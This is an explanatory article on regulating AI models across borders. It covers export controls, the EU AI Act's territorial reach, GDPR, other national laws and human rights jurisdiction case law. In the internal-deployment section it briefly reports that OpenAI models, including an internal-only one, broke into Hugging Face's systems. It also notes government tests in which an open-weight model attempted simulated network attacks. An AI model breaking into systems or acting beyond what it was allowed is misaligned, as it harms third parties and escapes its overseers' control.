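# Regulating AI models built in one jurisdiction and deployed in another

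## How a model built in one country reaches people in another

National laws, treaties and court rulings govern an AI model that a company builds in one country and people use in another. There is no world regulator for AI. Most of the rules come from older fields, such as product safety, data protection, export control, human rights and the law on which country's courts may hear a dispute. A small number of newer statutes deal with AI by name.

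Much of the difficulty concerns general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that companies often adapt to a particular job. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The developer is the company that trains a model and first supplies it. The home state is the country where the developer has its seat, and a receiving state is any country where people use the model or feel its effects.

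### Few builders, many users

Nearly all frontier models come from companies in the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts their share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent. It calls them "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double their 2024 total, according to Stanford University's AI Index as reported by The Next Web (2026).

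*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model when it is created, but still has some control over how companies deploy models there. France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but both companies were below the study's frontier threshold at the end of July 2026, based on estimates of the computing power they used.

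People disagree about how much that hold is worth. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse argues that a regulator with no frontier industry of its own is "always chasing systems it did not build". He is referring mainly to the European Union.

Many more countries use AI models than build them. ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a December 2026 OpenAI count reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The United States builds the most models but ranks twenty-first in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), with 31.3% of working-age people using generative AI, behind the United Kingdom at 42.2% and South Korea at 37.1%. Adoption is much lower in poorer regions, and Bengio and colleagues put it at probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin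 America. Almost every country receives models built elsewhere, including the United States and China, which receive each other's.

### Three routes across a border

A model can reach people abroad through the developer's own app, through an interface that other companies build on, or as a file that anyone can download. Where the model's weights end up matters most to a regulator. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy.

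When someone uses the developer's own app, their question travels to a data centre, which may be in their country, the developer's or a third country. The model runs there and the answer travels back, so the conversation crosses the border but the model's weights do not. The developer can read the conversation, filter it, change the model quickly, or close the service in one country while keeping it open in others. When Anthropic, an American developer, released its Fable 5 model in 2026, it required thirty-day retention of customer data so that it could study and block attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

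The second route is an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. The weights still stay on the developer's servers or in the data centres of a cloud company that resells access. The developer now shares control with the company that builds the product (a deployer, in the language of AI law), which writes the model's standing instructions, decides who may sign up and designs what the user sees. The developer may know nothing about the end user beyond the requests it receives, but it can still cut off the deployer's access.

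An episode in June 2026 showed how much control the developer, and therefore its home state, keeps on these two routes. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no contractual remedy. The controls ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

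The order also raised the question of what is legally exported when a foreigner uses a model on a distant server. The department's export office had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, contrasts those opinions with the June letter, in which the department treated API access as a controlled release. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because such controls had not traditionally covered it. The department's power was therefore doubtful, but the models went offline within hours.

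The third route is open weights, where the model itself crosses the border. The developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with the hardware can download them, run them and alter them by further training. After that the developer cannot see conversations or shut the model off. Licence terms may give it a legal claim against people who break them, but it may never identify those people. Open-weight models are no longer weak. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and scheduled its full weights for release within days. In tests by British and American government institutes, summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

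A national regulator has little power over copies of a model outside its borders. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists seven controls that a government could impose on those who run models, including identity checks on customers, output filters, rate limits and an off-switch. These controls bind a cooperative company inside the territory, but not a foreign state that runs its own copy or a foreign supplier that does not sell there. For a government that fears losing access to a model, this lack of outside control is an advantage, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to dependent states as a hedge against another loss of access like the one in June 2026.

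Open weights can also carry a legal problem from one country into another. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives the example of a developer that trains a model on the personal data of EU residents, probably in breach of EU data protection law. Someone else then downloads the model and fine-tunes it, training it a little further for a local purpose. It is unclear what a European regulator should do about the second person. Older AI systems seldom raised this problem because a company typically trained them on its own data for one task and kept the whole operation in one country.

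### The student in country D

A hypothetical case illustrates the legal questions. A developer trains a model in country A and serves it from data centres in country B. A firm in country C buys API access, builds a tutoring app and sells subscriptions in country D. A fifteen-year-old in D uses the app for homework, starts asking it about dieting, and follows advice that puts him in hospital. Neither company has an office in D.

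- Whose rules apply? Each of the four countries may have a law that covers some link in the chain, and the laws may differ on what a company must do before it offers a chatbot to a child.
- Who owes the student protection? He lives in D, but A is where somebody could have made the model safer before anyone used it.
- Who is responsible? The developer trained the model. The firm in C wrote the tutor's instructions and chose to sell it to teenagers. Each can point at the other.
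- Where can he sue? The courts of D are close to him and far from both companies.
- Who can compel the developer? A fine from D may go unpaid if the developer keeps nothing there to seize.

The delivery route affects which countries are involved and who controls the app. If the developer had published the model's weights, the firm in C could have run the tutor on its own machines without involving country B, and nobody in A could have switched the app off.

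### The power to regulate

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, its legal power over people and their conduct, into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules, under which D's parliament may require tutoring apps sold in D to check their users' ages. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to hear cases, under which a court in D may try the student's claim against the firm in C. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance, under which D's regulator may collect a fine from the firm's bank account in D.

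A state may have one of these powers without the others. D can write a rule that covers the developer in A, and its courts can give judgment against the developer, but D's inspectors may not enter the developer's offices in A or seize its servers in B unless those countries agree. International law gives states considerable freedom to legislate about events abroad but almost none to send officials there.

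To make a rule, a state still needs some link to what it regulates, usually territory. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that begins or ends within its borders, so B may set security standards for the data centres on its soil. Under the effects principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place entirely outside its borders but has substantial consequences inside them. For example, D might require the developer in A to test its models for dangerous dieting advice before release, because teenagers in D will use them. Nationality is another link, which lets A regulate its own developer even when the developer acts elsewhere.

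Courts have applied the effects principle in competition law since at least 1945, when a US appeals court used it in a case against the Aluminum Company of America. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a state may impose liability for conduct abroad that has consequences at home, even on people who owe it no allegiance. Governments now also rely on the principle in bribery, insolvency and criminal cases. Its weakness is that it has no obvious limit. A model with users in 150 countries has effects in all of them, and on a broad reading each could regulate the same training run.

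It is not always clear which principle fits a chatbot. An answer that a server in B generates and a phone in D displays arguably ends in D, so D can rely on territory. That argument is harder to make for a choice about training data made in A two years earlier. Legislators often avoid the question by making the duty depend on where the user is or where the sale takes place. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws cover any company that makes AI systems accessible to the state's residents, wherever the company is headquartered. The EU's AI Act ties most of its duties to supply on the EU market.

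### The people a state owes

Human rights treaties use "jurisdiction" in a different sense. Most of them oblige a state to secure the rights of people within its jurisdiction, meaning a relationship between the state and a person. Without that relationship, the state owes the person nothing under the treaty. Besson's *Extraterritoriality in international human rights law* criticises courts and scholars for often confusing the two senses. Regulatory jurisdiction is a right that a state may choose not to use, whereas human rights jurisdiction imposes duties on the state regardless of its wishes.

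On Besson's reading of the case law, the relationship exists when a state has effective control over a person. The control must be regular, or capable of becoming so, and must resemble the exercise of public authority, so a single military strike would not normally be enough. A state usually has this control over people because it controls the territory they are in, which is why courts presume the relationship for everyone inside a state's own borders. A state can also have it over an individual abroad, such as a prisoner held by its soldiers. Besson accepts that the control need not be physical, and that a government running a surveillance programme may control a person through their data, though this is harder to establish.

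A state can therefore owe people human rights duties without having the right to govern them, as when its army unlawfully occupies foreign land. It can also have the right to regulate a company without owing anything, under these treaties, to the people the company harms. In the student's case, D owes him protection because he lives on territory that D controls. Country A may regulate the developer, but that does not settle whether A owes the student anything. A controls the company, and Besson holds that control over the source of a harm is not control over its victim. She also writes that "can does not imply ought", so showing that A could have prevented the injury would not establish a duty.

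Several UN committees and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights take the opposite view, accepting that a state's control over the source of a harm can bring people abroad within its jurisdiction. On their view, A owes the student due diligence, meaning reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm by the developer. Besson's view implies that A owes him no such duty under human rights law, but she acknowledges that other rules of international law may prohibit states from causing harm through negligence. Her answer could change if A's intelligence service systematically collected his conversations with the tutor, since A might then have control over the student himself.

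## Which laws apply to a foreign developer

Each statute defines the link, or trigger, that brings a foreign company under it. The trigger may be a sale, an effect on local users, the handling of local people's data, or the training of a very large model. One product can meet the triggers of several statutes, so a developer whose only office is in California may also have duties under EU and South Korean law.

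### The data protection template

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, became a model for later laws covering companies that have no local office. Under Article 3, it applies in two main cases. A company with an establishment in the EU, such as a branch, must follow the GDPR when it handles personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, even if the servers are elsewhere. A company with no EU establishment must follow it when it handles the data of people in the EU in order to offer them goods or services, paid or free, or to monitor their behaviour there. Nationality is irrelevant, so an American tourist in Rome has the same protection as an Italian.

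Recital 23, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, requires signs that a company means to serve people in the EU, such as prices in a local currency. A website does not count as an offer just because Europeans can open it, but a chatbot with euro subscriptions clearly meets the test. The case is harder for a developer that sells nothing in Europe but trains on Europeans' social media posts, because the regulation would apply only if collecting the posts amounted to monitoring. French and Italian regulators found that Clearview AI, an American company, was monitoring people by building a face-recognition database from photographs on the web. Training a language model on web text is further from watching individuals, so whether it counts as monitoring is open to argument.

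### Supply and output under the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act is based on products instead of data, and it relies on a distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is something people can use that contains a model, such as a chatbot or a tutoring app. The company that develops either one and supplies it under its own name is its "provider", so a developer that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it is the provider of both.

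Article 2(1) lists everyone the Act covers, including importers, distributors and organisations in the EU that use AI systems. Two of its entries matter most to a foreign developer.

Point (a) covers providers that place a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service there, wherever they are based. Placing on the market means first supplying the system or model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use by a customer, or for the provider's own use, in the EU. The location of the data centre does not matter.

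Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". It mentions only systems, so a company that supplies just a model comes under the Act through point (a).

Legislators wrote point (c) to stop a company from sending work to a contractor abroad, having an AI system do it there, and bringing back the result, but the wording goes much further. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, warns that one piece of AI-generated content made in India and shared on social media in Europe could bring the AI system's original provider under the Act.

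Recital 22 is narrower, referring to output "intended to be used in the Union", as quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). A recital helps judges interpret an article but cannot override it, and the article does not mention intention. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in guidelines on transparency duties that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself trigger those duties. Slaughter and May object that it is unclear how a provider would prove that a use was unauthorised, since other Commission guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough.

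*Red Teaming AI Policy* identifies a possible way around point (c), which is to have a person review the AI system's output before anything is sent to the EU. If an AI system abroad ranks job applicants, and a manager abroad reads the ranking and sends a decision to an office in Paris, the company could argue that the output used in the EU came from the manager.

### When a model reaches the EU market

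The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules for models. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video from a prompt. The test has exceptions, such as a large model that can only transcribe speech, which is not general enough to qualify.

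According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is on the EU market once it first becomes available there through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. A developer that uploads open weights to a public repository for download in the EU has therefore put the model on the EU market, even if the developer never learns who downloaded it.

The Commission also treats a model as placed on the EU market when a developer outside the EU sells access to another non-EU company, and that company sells an app in the EU that uses the model. The developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from the model's distribution, in which case the app company takes over the provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

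The provider of a model must keep technical documentation, give app builders the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and don't have to appoint a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

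Supplying a model in the EU triggers these duties, but some of them cover work done earlier and elsewhere. Under Recital 106, the copyright policy should cover training wherever it took place. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that, for the most capable models, the duty to assess and reduce risks applies throughout the model's life, including development before release. A developer that wants European customers must therefore consider EU law before it starts training.

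### Models that never leave the company

Companies often use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that OpenAI later found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. It is disputed whether the AI Act covers a model that is only used internally.

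Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the EU AI Act can apply to AI that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supply "for own use in the Union", so giving staff in a Dublin office access to an internal system could be enough. Its definition of placing on the market refers to supply for use in the course of a commercial activity. The Act does not define that phrase, but an EU regulation on deforestation defines it to include use in a trader's own business. If the same meaning applies here, a company that uses a model in its own business has supplied it to the market. The Act could also cover an internal system outside the EU if, for example, the company used the system's output inside the EU.

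The Commission counts a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The law firm Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* gives two examples. A financial firm whose staff use the firm's own model for investment recommendations is covered because the model affects what clients receive, but a company whose model only helps employees draft internal reports is not covered.

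Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo reads the two together to mean that the Act does not cover work before internal deployment or a model used only for research, but does cover a model that also handles the company's hiring or customer service.

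On that reading, one of the uses least certain to fall under the Act is the one that worries many safety researchers most: a model in California helping to build its own successor. Its developer would say that research is the model's only purpose. A regulator could reply that the research is commercial and feeds directly into products sold in Europe, but no court has decided the point. California's SB 53, discussed below, avoids the problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

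### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will.

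A developer may rebut the presumption with benchmark results or other evidence that its model is weaker than the figure suggests, and the Commission decides. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Once a model is classified, its developer must evaluate it with adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

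Computing power is a poor measure of danger, although it is easy to count and therefore convenient for a regulator that cannot inspect a laboratory abroad. Slaughter and May point to distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability, but the Commission's guidelines do not count the computing power used to train the teacher towards the student's total. A specialised model for finding software flaws or designing proteins may also fall outside the systemic-risk rules, since the Act applies them only to general-purpose models. The Commission can designate a distilled general-purpose model as having systemic risk, if it acts quickly, but it cannot designate a specialised one.

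### What applies in late 2026

In July 2026 the EU adopted the "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Some guidance still gives the old dates. For example, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) includes high-risk requirements among those that applied from August 2026. The position in early December 2026 is set out below.

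- Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent joined them on 2 December 2026. It also covers general image tools whose makers have not taken reasonable precautions.
- The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.
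- Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, summarises them: providers must tell people when they are talking to a machine and put machine-readable marks on generated content, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Systems that were on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the marks.
- Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or exam marking, now start on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

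The amended Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market or in use when its high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launches a system for private customers before December 2027 may therefore avoid the rules for years.

### Other countries' triggers

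South Korea, China, California and New York chose different triggers. The table sets them beside the two EU laws.

| Law | What brings a foreign developer under it | Size threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 3 | An establishment in the EU, offering goods or services to people there, or monitoring their behaviour there | None | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(1) | Supplying a system or model in the EU, or a system whose output people use there | 10²⁵ operations for the presumption of systemic risk | Partly in force; high-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
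| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea | 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria, for safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Providing generative AI services to the public in mainland China | None | In force since August 2023 |
| California, SB 53 | Training a frontier model, or starting to; the law has no territorial clause | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
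| New York, RAISE Act | A frontier model developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Signed December 2025, amended in 2026; applies from January 2027 |

South Korea's AI Basic Act writes the effects principle into statute. Article 4 covers conduct abroad that affects the domestic market or users, even if the company sells nothing in Korea. Read literally, it is broader than point (a) of the EU Act. In practice, the duties fall on AI businesses, which must, for example, tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI. Large foreign companies must also appoint a domestic representative.

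China's measures apply to foreign companies that offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, and Article 20 lets the internet regulator have a non-compliant foreign service blocked. The measures do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

California and New York base their laws on who developed the model. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a model above the threshold, whether or not it has sold anything. Unlike the EU Act, SB 53 has no provision on foreign developers. A court would have to decide how far it applies to a laboratory in Beijing or Paris, probably based on the laboratory's dealings with California and the US Constitution's limits on state laws. New York's law requires at least a partial connection to the state, which a developer with users there would find hard to deny.

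The thresholds also cover different companies. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California or New York.

### The student's tutor under each law

Suppose first that country D, where the student lives, is in the EU. The firm in C sells subscriptions there, so it has placed an AI system on the EU market and must make clear that the tutor is a machine. The GDPR also applies to the firm because it offers a service to people in the EU. The developer in A has dealt only with the firm in C. On the Commission's reading, its model still reached the EU market inside the app, so the developer must meet the requirements for documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary unless it had clearly kept the model out of the EU. These obligations apply even though the data centres are in B.

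None of these duties deals directly with dieting advice to a fifteen-year-old. The high-risk rules, which include risk management and human oversight, would come closer. They apply to systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in educational institutions, so a tutor that marks work for schools could be covered, but a homework app sold to families probably would not be. A version for private schools would stay exempt if the firm launched it before December 2027 and did not significantly redesign it. A version for state schools would probably have to comply by 2 August 2030, the Act's deadline for systems meant for public authorities. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also look for large-scale risks to public health. One student's illness would be evidence of such a risk, but a single case would hardly be large enough to count as one.

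If D is South Korea, both companies affect users there, and the student should at least have known that he was using generative AI. If D is China, the firm must meet the rules for public services or risk being blocked. If D is California, the developer comes under SB 53, but that law focuses on catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If D has no AI statute, the student depends on general consumer, data protection and liability law.

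A company that meets none of the triggers may still have to follow the rules because its customers insist. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* separates direct legal exposure from exposure through contracts, procurement and access to EU business. A European school might refuse to buy the app without proof that the underlying model complies with the AI Act, and the firm in C would then ask the developer for that proof.

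### What the home states require

Country A is most likely to be the United States or China, so their laws bear on the student even if he lives elsewhere.

California, home to most leading American developers, has the most developed rules. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on each new frontier model when they release it, and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not limit the victims to Californians, so developers must also consider attacks that their models might enable abroad. People abroad can read the published frameworks but cannot enforce them, because only California's attorney general may sue for penalties under the Act.

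Chinese law gives foreign users less protection. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a developer that served only foreign customers. The leading Chinese developers do serve the home market, and foreigners may benefit from safety work done for Chinese users. But the regulator designed its assessment for China, and its check for conformity with "core socialist values" is of little use to people elsewhere.

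The EU has a similar gap when it is the home state, because exporting a system does not by itself bring it under Article 2. If a French developer supplied a system only outside the EU and nobody used its output in the EU, point (a) would not cover it, even if the Act bans such systems within the EU.

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models, but the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, can help foreigners in some cases. A 2006 amendment extends the Act to foreign commerce if material conduct takes place in the United States, and the Commission may seek restitution for foreign victims. If the developer in A were American and had misled customers about its model's safety for teenagers, the Commission could act for the student in D, but it would not have to. The amendment expires in September 2027 unless Congress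 renews it.

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law. They are described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

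Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. If approval before release became law, it could protect people abroad more than any receiving state's rule, because it would apply before American developers sent their models anywhere. But foreign governments would have no vote on what the regulator tested for.

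### The self-determination objection

Laws that apply to foreign developers raise a question of legitimacy, since the people who must obey them often had no part in making them. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, over a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to people and events abroad unless a specific rule forbids it.

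Critics reply that a specific rule, the right of all peoples to self-determination, does forbid much extraterritorial regulation. The two main UN human rights covenants of 1966 recognise this right, which includes choosing the laws one lives under. Critics argue that a state that regulates foreigners in their own country without their consent subjects them to foreign rule, as colonial powers did when they applied their own law in China and the Ottoman Empire. The objection does not apply when a state regulates its own citizens abroad or enforces norms that the other people has already accepted, for example in a treaty. EU rules on how American companies deploy AI do not automatically fall under either exception.

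Defenders of these laws answer that a state regulating sales to its own residents is acting within its own territory. Germany does not govern Japan by requiring seat belts in Japanese cars sold in Germany. The rule doesn't restrict what people drive in Japan, and a manufacturer that dislikes it can sell elsewhere. Germans have a right to self-determination too, which includes deciding what may enter their market.

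The reply is convincing for point (a) of the AI Act and for China's measures, since the developer chose to offer its product in the EU or China. It is weaker where the developer made no such choice. A company in India whose customer's picture ends up on a European phone has not entered the European market in any ordinary sense. Likewise, a company covered by Korea's law has not entered the Korean market if its only link to Korea is an effect it did not seek. Courts have good reason to follow Recital 22, because its emphasis on intended use brings the EU trigger closer to a sale.

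Duties that apply to training are the hardest to classify. The EU requires a copyright policy only from developers that supply the EU, but developers train a model once. Slaughter and May note that serving a different model in each region often takes too much computing power to be practical. A rule for European sales can therefore change the model that Brazilians use, although Brazilians had no vote on it. The seat-belt comparison fails here, because a car maker can fit different belts for different countries. But Brazil is not bound by EU law and can still set its own rules or use another model. The change comes from the developer's choice to build one product for everyone, so it is a weaker case of foreign rule than a law that binds Brazilians directly.

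The objection also assumes that a strong state is imposing its law on a weaker one. In AI the company is often the stronger party, and a state that depends on an American or Chinese model is trying to keep some control over its own affairs when it sets conditions for that model. If such a state could regulate only with the agreement of the developer's home state, its residents would be subject to the developer's rules and any that the home state added.

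## What the country where a model is built owes people abroad

Unlike most receiving states, a home state can require changes to a model before anyone abroad uses it. Courts and UN bodies disagree about whether it owes those users anything. The most detailed case law comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 countries that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. These include France and the United Kingdom, where companies train large models, but not the United States or China.

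### Control over territory or over a person

Article 1 of the Convention obliges each state to secure rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction". In human rights law, jurisdiction means a relationship between the state and the person, and the Court must find that this relationship exists before it examines what the state did.

The facts behind a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights must in principle have taken place on the territory of the state concerned, according to the *Guide on Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). The Court's registry writes the guide, which does not bind the judges. A state is responsible for what it does to anyone on its territory, whether or not the person lives there or entered lawfully.

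If the facts took place elsewhere, the judges ask whether the state had effective control over a foreign area, usually after military action, or whether its agents had authority and control over a particular person, such as a prisoner. If neither applies, they may ask whether special features connect the person to the state, but they rarely find a strong enough connection.

The leading early case is *Banković* (2001). In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, and one survivor and relatives of the dead brought a complaint against the European members of NATO. The Court rejected the argument that people come within a state's jurisdiction whenever they suffer the effects of what it does. It also held that a state could not owe a person only some of the Convention's rights. The Court has since abandoned the second point and accepts that rights can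 be "divided and tailored" to the situation, so a state that detains someone abroad owes that person the rights relevant to a detainee. But it still does not accept that causing an effect abroad is enough to establish jurisdiction.

In *Al-Skeini* (2011), the Court found a sufficient link between the United Kingdom and six Iraqis whom British troops had killed during the occupation of Iraq. The link existed because the United Kingdom, with the United States, had taken on some of the normal powers of a government there, including keeping order. The forces flying over Belgrade had no such role on the ground.

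The European Court of Human Rights has extended jurisdiction based on control over a person to single acts of violence at close quarters, such as state agents killing someone in another European country. In 2021 it refused to extend it to bombing and shelling during active fighting between Russia and Georgia, but in July 2025 it held that Russia had jurisdiction over people affected by its military attacks in Ukraine. None of these situations resembles someone using a chatbot that a private company runs from another continent.

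### Searching foreigners' data from home

In surveillance cases, judges do not need the exceptions, because they decide that the interference happened on the state's own soil. The European Court of Human Rights first did this in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023). Joshua Wieder, an IT professional in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian security researcher in Berlin, believed that British intelligence agencies might have collected their messages in bulk. This was plausible because an official British review in 2015 had estimated that between 10% and 25% of the world's international telephone and internet traffic passes through the United Kingdom on undersea cables.

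A British tribunal dismissed the claimants' human rights claims because they lived abroad. The government defended the decision at the European Court of Human Rights by arguing that privacy cannot be separated from the person, so any interference took place in Florida and Berlin, where the claimants lived.

The Court disagreed. It divided bulk interception into four stages: collecting messages, searching them with selectors, having analysts examine the results, and keeping and using the product. The intrusion grows at each stage, and the serious part is the searching, examination and use, all of which British agencies did in the United Kingdom, as far as the Court knew. The judges compared this to a search of someone's home, which happens where the home is even if the owner is abroad. The two men were therefore within ordinary territorial jurisdiction. The Court also found a breach of their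 right to privacy, mainly because no independent body authorised the warrants and the agencies did not have to disclose their categories of search terms when applying.

A year later the Court applied the same reasoning to police hacking. EncroChat was an encrypted phone service that criminals favoured, with a server in Roubaix, France. French investigators used it to plant spyware on the handsets. After a month they were collecting data from 31,477 phones in 121 countries, only 380 of them in France. They passed the British users' data to British police, and two men in prison in the United Kingdom complained against France.

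In *A.L. c. France et E.J. c. France* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024), France argued that the server's location was accidental and that it had handed over only raw, pseudonymous data, which became personal when British detectives identified the users. The judges answered that French officers had launched the attack, stored the data and shared it from French territory, and that it made no difference that part of the effect occurred in phones abroad. They also said that data that could identify a person was personal from the start. The applicants still lost because they had not used a remedy available to them in France (European Court of Human Rights, *Inadmissibility decision concerning France*, 2024).

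In both cases the state's own agents acted at home and interfered with something located there. But the Court observed in *Wieder* that some parts of private life, such as physical integrity, are hard to separate from the body. The student's illness therefore happened in D, wherever the servers were. His conversations with the tutor are more like the intercepted messages, because they sit on computers in B and the developer's staff in A may be able to read them.

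The Convention also obliges states to protect private life against companies. If an interference with messages takes place where someone searches them, a developer in France that misused foreigners' chat logs would be interfering with their privacy in France, and France might owe them protection because the interference happened on its territory. No court has yet decided this question. The argument would cover what a company does with the student's data, but not the harm that its model's advice did to his health.

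### Control over the source of a harm

The European Court of Human Rights refused to go further in a climate case, *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people in Portugal complained about heatwaves, wildfires and smoke, which they blamed on greenhouse gas emissions allowed by their own government and 32 others. The foreign governments controlled the emissions, or could have, but they did not control Portugal or the applicants.

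The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, accepted much of the factual case, agreeing that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, that those emissions are causally linked to harm beyond their borders, and that climate change threatens humanity's existence. It still unanimously rejected the complaint against every state except Portugal, and it rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts.

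The court's main reason was that jurisdiction outside a state's territory requires control over the person, whereas the applicants had proposed control over the person's "Convention interests". The judges found no support for that test in their case law, apart from the special case of intentional killing by state agents. They had already held that a state does not acquire jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its domestic decisions affect them. For example, Belgium's handling of visa requests from Syrians in Lebanon did not bring those people within its jurisdiction. Being able to help people abroad does not give a state jurisdiction over them either.

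The seriousness of the threat did not change this. The state's duties depended on jurisdiction, so the judges had to settle jurisdiction first and would not infer it from a strong argument about what the state should have done.

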